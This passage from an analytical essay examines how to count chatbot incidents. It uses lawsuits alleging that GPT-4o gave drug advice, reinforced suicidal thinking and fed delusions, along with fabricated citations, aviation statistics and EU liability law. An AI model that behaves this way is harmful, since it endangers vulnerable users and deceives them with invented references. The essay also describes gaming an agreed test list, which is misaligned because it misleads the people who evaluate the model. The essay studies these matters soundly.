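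Outsiders can't run this test because OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, according to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*. OpenAI could run it only if it kept a working copy of the model. The same limits apply to Raine's conversations, which were also with GPT-4o.

If the reference class is first questions about drugs, the refusal counts as a success. But people can ask again, and a refusal rate for first questions doesn't show what happens when they do. Suppose a chatbot has a 2% chance of giving dangerous advice each time someone asks. It would refuse 98% of first questions, yet someone who asked 50 times would have a 64% chance of getting the advice at least once. This assumes the attempts are independent, which they rarely are within one conversation. Once the chatbot has given dangerous advice, that answer becomes part of the next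 input and could make further advice more likely.

Whole exchanges are the better reference class for explaining the responses Nelson received, because he kept asking questions after the first one. A class of all health questions would be far too broad. CNA cites an OpenAI report that 40 million users ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day, and most presumably don't ask how to mix recreational drugs.

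OpenAI's statement that the version is no longer available matters to people who use ChatGPT now, but it doesn't change how likely the advice was in 2025. Nelson's mother told Scripps News that the company had called GPT-4o safe too, so she was not convinced by its assurances about newer versions.

Even a single rate for GPT-4o might mix two versions of the product. Raine's parents allege that OpenAI loosened its rules on self-harm in February 2025, when the model was already in use.

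Nelson's parents also argue that California law makes OpenAI liable for harm from its product no matter how "stochastic", or random, the product is. If the court accepts this argument, OpenAI could not escape liability just by showing that the advice was improbable. The parents would still have to prove that ChatGPT caused the harm.

### One question with no history

The Raine and Nelson cases involve long histories, but some incidents arise from a single message. In 2022 a user of the programmers' forum Hacker News asked ChatGPT for references on the mathematical properties of lists and reported that it had made them up. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and failures involving AI, includes the report in *Incident 464*.

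The question was the first message in the conversation, so anyone could have measured the replay rate at the time by pasting it into new chats.

But even in this simple case, the rate depends on the denominator. Suppose ChatGPT lists ten references in each reply, and each reference has an independent 20% chance of being invented. Then 20% of references are invented, but 89% of replies contain at least one invented reference.

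Incident 464 also covers more than this one reply. Its entry describes ChatGPT giving users false citations in general, so a single incident in the database represents an unknown number of conversations.

### When two cases count as the same incident

In the AI Incident Database, a "variant" is a case with the same causes, harms and AI system as one already listed. The editors group variants under the first reported incident instead of giving each its own entry. They also accept variants that nobody has reported elsewhere, so the database could include cases that never made the news.

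This definition is a rule for choosing a reference class. Like the substantial similarity test that courts use for accidents, it requires someone to decide how closely each feature must match. "The same AI system" could mean ChatGPT, GPT-4o or GPT-4o with a particular set of hidden instructions. "The same cause" could be as broad as the chatbot agreeing with a distressed user or as narrow as a particular filter failing.

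The AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT users* page lists Raine's death and the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, as separate incidents. Both entries name GPT-4o, and in both the parents allege that ChatGPT reinforced suicidal thinking. On a broad reading of the definition, the second could instead be a variant of the first.

There are also reasons to classify the two cases separately. Raine's parents rely partly on messages that OpenAI's software flagged for self-harm. Habib's father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia", an ancient Greek term for living well, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions. Neither word would ordinarily suggest self-harm, so a safeguard that caught the danger in one case might miss it in the other. This difference would matter to an engineer looking for the cause, but a count of deaths that families blame on ChatGPT would include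 both cases.

Some entries are much broader than others, but each counts as one incident. One covers "large-scale" mental health crises allegedly associated with ChatGPT, while another covers a couple who missed a ropeway in Japan after ChatGPT reportedly gave them the wrong hours. The number of variants is also a poor measure of how often something recurs, since the variant shown under incident 464 is placeholder text dated 1 January 2000.

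The same conversations can also lead to more than one harm. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Separate lawsuits for their estates allege that ChatGPT had fed his delusions. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the Soelberg estate's suit because his family had also filed the Adams estate's suit in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He wrote that whether the model encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death was "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it did so in a way that caused Soelberg's. Under the database's definition, a different harm would also be enough to make a separate incident.

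State governments have grouped cases much more broadly. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, citing harms that range from suicide to poor tax advice (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). These harms have little in common as model failures, but they belong together in these lawsuits because the main allegation is that OpenAI made false claims about safety.

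### What 499 incidents can show without a denominator

Researchers have used incident databases to study which harms are most common. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, combined the AI Incident Database with a similar collection and kept the 499 incidents in which a generative AI system was at fault. Two of the researchers classified each incident by who suffered, what the harm was and what went wrong.

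One study of incident databases classified 198 incidents as malicious use, such as deepfake scams, and 56 as hallucination, in which a system presents false information as fact. An incident could have several causes. Both problems occur, and malicious use appears more often in these databases. It may not be more common in the world, because the two kinds of incident may not be equally likely to be reported. If malicious use were 100 times as likely to be reported, hallucination would be about 28 times as common as malicious use.

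Courts are a good example of uneven reporting. Li and colleagues found several incidents in which someone presented false information from an AI system to a court. Lawyers and judges check citations, and their disputes leave a public record, whereas an invented reference in a private report could easily go unnoticed.

The study also can't give a rate per conversation, because the databases don't record conversations in which nothing went wrong. Systems that produce text account for 219 of the incidents, and systems that produce audio account for 49. Text systems could still be safer per use if people use them more than about four and a half times as often as audio systems.

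The five incidents labelled "loss of life" are not necessarily five deaths, because when a report didn't show whether harm had occurred, the researchers classified the incident as if the worst case had happened. Both databases also define an incident as a single event, so they are likely to miss harm that builds up over months. Raine's case has an entry because it ended in a death, but a teenager who became steadily more isolated might never appear.

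Li and colleagues acknowledge that their data are probably not representative, but the study is still useful for finding kinds of harm that a company's own counts could miss. Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as the subject of a deepfake. Suzanne Adams would be another example if the allegations are true. A rate per user can leave such people out, because they are not in the denominator and their injuries may not appear in the logs.

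### Why published incidents tend to involve risky inputs

Published incidents would overrepresent risky inputs compared with a chatbot's overall use even if every harmful reply were equally likely to become public, because risky inputs are more likely to produce harmful replies.

Suppose that people send 1,000 types of prompt equally often. For 990 of them the chance of a harmful reply is 1 in 10,000, and for the other ten it is 10%. A million messages would give these results on average:

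| Type of prompt | Messages | Replay rate | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 990 safer types | 990,000 | 0.01% | 99 |
| 10 dangerous types | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
| All types | 1,000,000 | 0.11% on average | 1,099 |

The class rate is 0.11%, but 91% of the harmful replies come from the ten dangerous types. If an investigator picks one of the 1,099 harmful replies at random and reruns its input, the expected replay rate is

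(1,000 × 10% + 99 × 0.01%) / 1,099 ≈ 9.1%

This is 83 times the class rate. The general formula follows from the weights. The chance that a harmful reply came from input x is w(x) · p(x) / R, so the expected replay rate is

Σ w(x) · p(x)² / Σ w(x) · p(x) = E[p²] / E[p]

Here E means the average over all inputs, weighted by use. The same quantity equals E[p] + Var(p)/E[p], where Var(p), the variance, measures how much the replay rates differ. If every input had the same replay rate, the variance would be zero and incidents would be typical of ordinary use. The more the rates differ, the less an incident shows about the average.

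In the invented case of the man who lost his job, every hostile reply came from a conversation that had a 3% chance of producing one, so the formula gives an expected replay rate of 3%, whatever the rate for the whole product. Multiplying 3% by the number of conversations on the product would be the wrong way to estimate how many people had received such replies.

Replays can also suggest that an incident was a fluke. Before any replays, an incident from the 1,000 prompt types has a 91% chance of involving a dangerous type. If 50 replays are all harmless, that chance falls to about 5%, because a dangerous type would produce 50 harmless replies in a row only about once in 200 attempts. That leaves a 95% chance that a safer prompt produced a rare bad reply. This calculation requires knowing how many prompts of each type there are. The example specifies that mix, but an investigator with a real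 incident would have to estimate it.

The expected replay rate can also depend on how incidents become public. If journalists reported only incidents in which one rerun also produced a harmful reply, nearly all the published cases would involve dangerous types, and the rate would rise to almost 10%. If people were 20 times as likely to share a harmful reply when it came from a safer prompt, perhaps because it was more surprising, the rate would fall to about 3.4%, which is still about 30 times the class rate.

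The formula applies less directly to the Raine and Nelson cases, because they came to light after deaths and not simply because ChatGPT had given a bad reply. Selecting cases by death also selects users who were already in danger. OpenAI estimates that more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent in ChatGPT, so some would die by suicide even if every reply were good. The transcripts are therefore better evidence of what ChatGPT contributed than the number of deaths among its users is.

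## Conventions that could fix the choice

Some fields now set the reference class by agreement or by law instead of looking for the one correct class. A chatbot company, its critics and its regulators could do the same for incident reports, but they would have to check what each rule leaves out and who benefits from it.

### Flights or flight hours

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) calculates accident rates per hour flown and per departure. The table shows ten-year totals from the NTSB's *Aviation Statistical Reports* for nonscheduled airlines, which fly cargo and some charters, and from the NTSB series for commuter flights, which are scheduled services in small aircraft.

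| US flights, 2002–2011 | Nonscheduled airlines | Commuter flights |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 50 | 44 |
| Average flight | 3 hours | 32 minutes |
| Accidents per 100,000 flight hours | 0.87 | 1.47 |
| Accidents per 100,000 departures | 2.62 | 0.78 |
| Fatal accidents | 6 | 2 |

Commuter flights had a higher accident rate than nonscheduled airlines per hour flown, but a lower one per departure. The ranking reverses because the rate per departure is the rate per hour multiplied by the average length of a flight, and the nonscheduled flights were nearly six times as long. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. The NTSB figures for 2011 alone show the same reversal, but with only three accidents in one group and four in the other.

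Changing the denominator can also change the size of a gap without changing the ranking. In *Absolute Zero*, Darby (2012) found that the accident rate for commuter flights in 2011 was 2.3 times that of large scheduled airlines when measured per departure, and eight times when measured per flight hour.

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) calculates accident rates per departure, because accidents correlate more strongly with departures than with flight hours. This may be because accidents are not spread evenly over flight time. Of the 36 accidents Boeing lists for 2025, 16 happened during landing and six during cruise, although landing takes about 1% of a 90-minute flight and cruising 57%.

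A chatbot company could test counts of conversations and messages in the same way, to see which tracks harmful replies more closely. If most harmful replies come late in long conversations, as they did for the man who lost his job, neither count will track them very well. A count of conversations gives a two-message request for a recipe the same weight as his two-hour conversation. A company could also easily lower its rate per conversation by counting each long chat as two, without changing any replies.

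Changing what a class includes can have an even larger effect. In March 1997, scheduled passenger flights in aircraft with ten or more seats were removed from the commuter category. Commuter accidents fell from 11 in 1996 to 8 in 1998, but the rate per flight hour rose almost sixfold because the category had lost nearly nine-tenths of its flight hours. The small aircraft that remained had probably not become much more dangerous. A chatbot company could lower the reported incident rate for its main product by moving teenagers' accounts into a separate one.

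The outcome criterion can remove an accident from the count. Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787, crashed in June 2025 and killed 260 people. Boeing leaves it out of the summary because an international study group had classified it as "unknown or undetermined", a category Boeing excludes until official investigators decide otherwise. The summary therefore lists 83 deaths and no lost 787s for 2025. Boeing discloses the omission in a note and applies the rule to every manufacturer, so a careful reader can correct for it. A chatbot company that left out incidents "still under investigation", and controlled the investigation, could keep an incident out of its figures for years.

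### Drug reports with no denominator

Drug regulators often have to work without any denominator. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects voluntarily, many cases go unreported, and nobody knows exactly how many people took the drug. The reports can't give a rate, so analysts compare proportions within them. In this invented example, drug A has an unusual share of reports about the liver:

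| | Reports of liver injury | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 30 | 1,000 | 3% |
| All other drugs | 2,000 | 200,000 | 1% |

Dividing 3% by 1% gives a proportional reporting ratio of 3, which doesn't show that drug A triples the risk of liver injury. If doctors had reported only half as many of each of drug A's side effects, the figures would be 15 out of 500 and the ratio would still be 3. The method can therefore pick out a suspicious drug even when most cases go unreported, as long as doctors underreport all of its side effects about equally.

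Uneven reporting can distort the ratio in either direction. If a newspaper story about drug A prompted 60 more reports of liver injury, the ratio would rise to about 8.5. If the manufacturer passed on 2,000 reports of mild headaches, liver injury would make up only 30 of 3,000 reports, or 1%, and the signal would disappear.

The same calculation would work on complaints about chatbots. If insults make up a much larger share of complaints about one model than about others, an engineer has a reason to investigate, even though the people who complain aren't a representative sample of users.

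Drug investigators can also infer cause from a single patient. If a rash clears up when the patient stops taking the drug and comes back when the patient starts again, the drug probably caused it. Investigators call restarting the drug a rechallenge, and it is often too dangerous to try. Replaying the man's conversation is a rechallenge that harms no one, and a tester can repeat it 400 times.

### Uses that companies have to foresee

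Lawmakers can also fix part of the class. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) is a revised law on defective products that covers software. Member states have to put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market from that date. By June only Hungary had done so, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Five days before the deadline, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not published a draft. Older products stay under the previous law unless the company substantially modifies them. A software update can count as a substantial modification.

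Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its "reasonably foreseeable use". The preamble to the Council of the European Union's text defines this as the intended use, the ordinary use, and any use that could result from lawful and readily predictable behaviour. Foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the predictable behaviour of children.

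That settles some disputes about which inputs belong in the class. A company probably couldn't exclude every conversation about suicide just by forbidding the subject in its terms of use, as OpenAI tried to do in the Raine case. A court can still reduce damages if the injured person was partly at fault.

However, the rule provides no weights and doesn't specify how closely to describe a use. Any chatbot company can foresee that people who have lost their jobs will confide in its product, but not these particular sixty messages. A judge therefore chooses a reference class by choosing how to describe the man's use, and that choice determines whether the use was foreseeable.

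The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses a similar phrase, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Developers of systems that the act treats as high-risk must assess the dangers of both intended use and such misuse. Most general chatbots are not in that category. Where the duty applies, the developer chooses the scenarios, and could list "distressed users" as a foreseeable group and test each such user with a single message in a new chat.

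Both laws therefore stop a company from counting only the conversations it approves of, and stop a claimant from relying on a use that nobody could have expected. Between those limits, they mostly restate the question of which conversations to count.

Another rule in the directive may make rates unnecessary. If a claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption. The preamble gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes, where the claimant doesn't need to show how many other bottles stayed whole. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) describes a comparable "malfunction doctrine" in American courts, which lets claimants use circumstantial evidence when a product fails at what it was plainly meant to do.

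An article on the Oxford Law Blogs (2022) takes the opposite approach for self-driving cars, arguing that one accident is no evidence that a car is unreasonably dangerous and that people should look at its performance per kilometre. The two positions are compatible, because good drivers also crash, sometimes through somebody else's fault, while a sound bottle never explodes in ordinary use. A chatbot that tells a distressed man to stop bothering people seems closer to the bottle. One that occasionally gets a drug interaction wrong is closer to the car, since doctors also make that mistake. A company defending the hostile reply would presumably compare it to a car accident, because that would make the product-wide rate relevant.

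The man would face two other obstacles. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and certain losses of property and data, so an insult alone isn't enough. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) notes that information, such as media content, is not a product under the directive, so a company might argue that a bad reply is only bad information.

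The rules on disclosure may matter more for measuring a rate than those on foreseeable use. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. According to the preamble, this includes documents it must create by compiling or classifying what it already holds. A judge could therefore order a company to count hostile replies in its logs, if that was necessary and proportionate, and would presume a defect if the company failed to comply. In October 2026 the Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation proposed treating AI systems as products in the UK too, with a rebuttable presumption of defect where evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain.

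### Four ways to report an incident

No law yet prescribes which rate to publish after a chatbot incident. Four conventions are plausible, and each suits a different question:

| What the report gives | Question it answers best | Easiest way to bias it |
|---|---|---|
| The replay rate alone | What caused this reply? | Leave out part of the full input |
| The rate in a prompt neighbourhood fixed before sampling | Has the company repaired the fault? | Add harmless wordings |
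| The rate in a random sample of traffic, under an agreed protocol | How exposed is the public? | Agree to too small a sample |
| A table of rates from narrow to broad | Is the product defective? | Omit the most damaging row |

The replay rate requires the fewest choices, and comparing replays with and without one feature can isolate a cause. A company can distort the rate by leaving out stored memory that made the conversation go wrong, and a critic can do so by testing many conversations and publishing the worst. If 50 conversations all have a true rate of 1% and someone runs each 100 times, the highest result will most likely be 4% by chance. A new set of replays of the chosen conversation would expose the inflated rate.

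A prompt neighbourhood is better than the replay rate for judging a repair, because a company can bring the replay rate to zero by blocking one conversation. Fixing the wordings in advance prevents either side from adding or dropping some after seeing which ones fail, but the average still depends on which wordings are chosen. In the earlier example, one wording in ten is dangerous and the average is 1%. A company that persuaded everyone to double the list with harmless wordings would halve the average to 0.5%, and a critic could raise it by proposing angrier wordings.

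The company could also test wordings privately before proposing them, or train the model on the agreed list. To guard against this, each side could write half of the wordings, and a third party could keep some of them secret until the company has finished its repair. If the rate then falls from 1% to zero on the published wordings but stays at 1% on the secret ones, the company has not fixed the underlying fault.

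For public exposure, a random sample of traffic is the natural choice, because it weights each kind of conversation by how often users have it. The protocol has to specify the sample size. In Getty's case, the judge would not let a party complain about a sample it had agreed to. At the invented rate of 1 in 2 million, a sample of 10,000 conversations has a 99.5% chance of containing no hostile reply, so a company that knew this could agree to that size, confident that none would turn up.

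The dates need as much care, because a company would prefer to start the day after a repair, while its critics would prefer the week of a faulty update. The protocol also has to cover deleted and temporary chats, and the errors of the classifier used for counting.

A judge deciding whether a product is defective probably needs more than one of these figures. A narrow rate can show that the chatbot fails on an input someone actually sent, and wider rates can show whether it also fails in other foreseeable uses. The NTSB's tables already print accidents per flight hour, per mile and per departure side by side, so a reader can see that the ranking reverses. The tables also list 50 accidents in 2011 for air taxis and similar on-demand flights, but leave their rate per departure blank because nobody had the number of departures.

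Whoever draws up the table can still leave out a row, such as long conversations about losing a job. A standard list of rows would make that harder. If each row also gave the number of trials, the unit, the outcome criterion and who chose the inputs, a reader could see that "0 of 2,000" came from a single message with no history. The company and the journalist could still each quote the row they prefer. But the table is the hardest of the four conventions to exploit, because it can include the figures from the other three as rows.

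### How far purpose settles the matter

Matching conventions to questions assumes that someone's purpose determines the right class. Aviation supports this well, because a pilot and an airport need different accident rates and each would plan worse with the other's. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year and wants to know the chance of an accident in that time needs the rate per flight hour, which gives about 1.2% on commuter flights and 0.7% with nonscheduled airlines. An airport planning rescue cover for its next 10,000 departures needs the rate per departure, which gives it more reason to worry about the nonscheduled flights.

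But one purpose can still allow several classes or criteria. The pilot presumably cares more about being killed than about a damaged wing. Nonscheduled airlines had six fatal accidents in 5.7 million flight hours and commuter flights had two in 3 million, so when only fatal accidents count, the nonscheduled airlines look worse per hour as well. The ranking has changed even though the purpose and the denominator haven't. With so few fatal accidents, the difference could easily be chance. The pilot has to choose between the unreliable fatal accident rate and a fairly reliable rate that includes less important accidents.

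A chatbot company can get stuck in the same way when deciding whether a person should check a conversation. Suppose the user is a woman who has just lost her job. As before, a check costs 1 unit and a hostile reply does 10,000 units of harm. Her conversation is long, and long conversations about losing a job turn hostile 1 time in 520. She has also mentioned seeing a therapist, and among job-loss conversations where users mention one, the rate is 1 in 20,000. Too few conversations have both features to estimate a separate rate for them.

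The first rate implies that a check would prevent about 19 units of harm, and the second implies half a unit, which is less than the check costs. The company's single purpose rules out the product-wide rate but leaves two relevant classes, neither of which contains the other. A statistical score such as AIC can't help much when almost no cases belong to both.

The remaining disagreement doesn't matter if both rates lead to the same decision. Both would justify a check that cost only 0.3 units, for example, so it is worth comparing the decisions before arguing about the classes. When the decisions do differ, the company needs a rule that it adopted before the case came up. Always using the higher rate would protect users better than always using the lower one, but the company would pay for some unnecessary checks. Probability theory gives no reason to prefer either rule, and the people who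 would bear the risk have a reasonable claim to help choose it.
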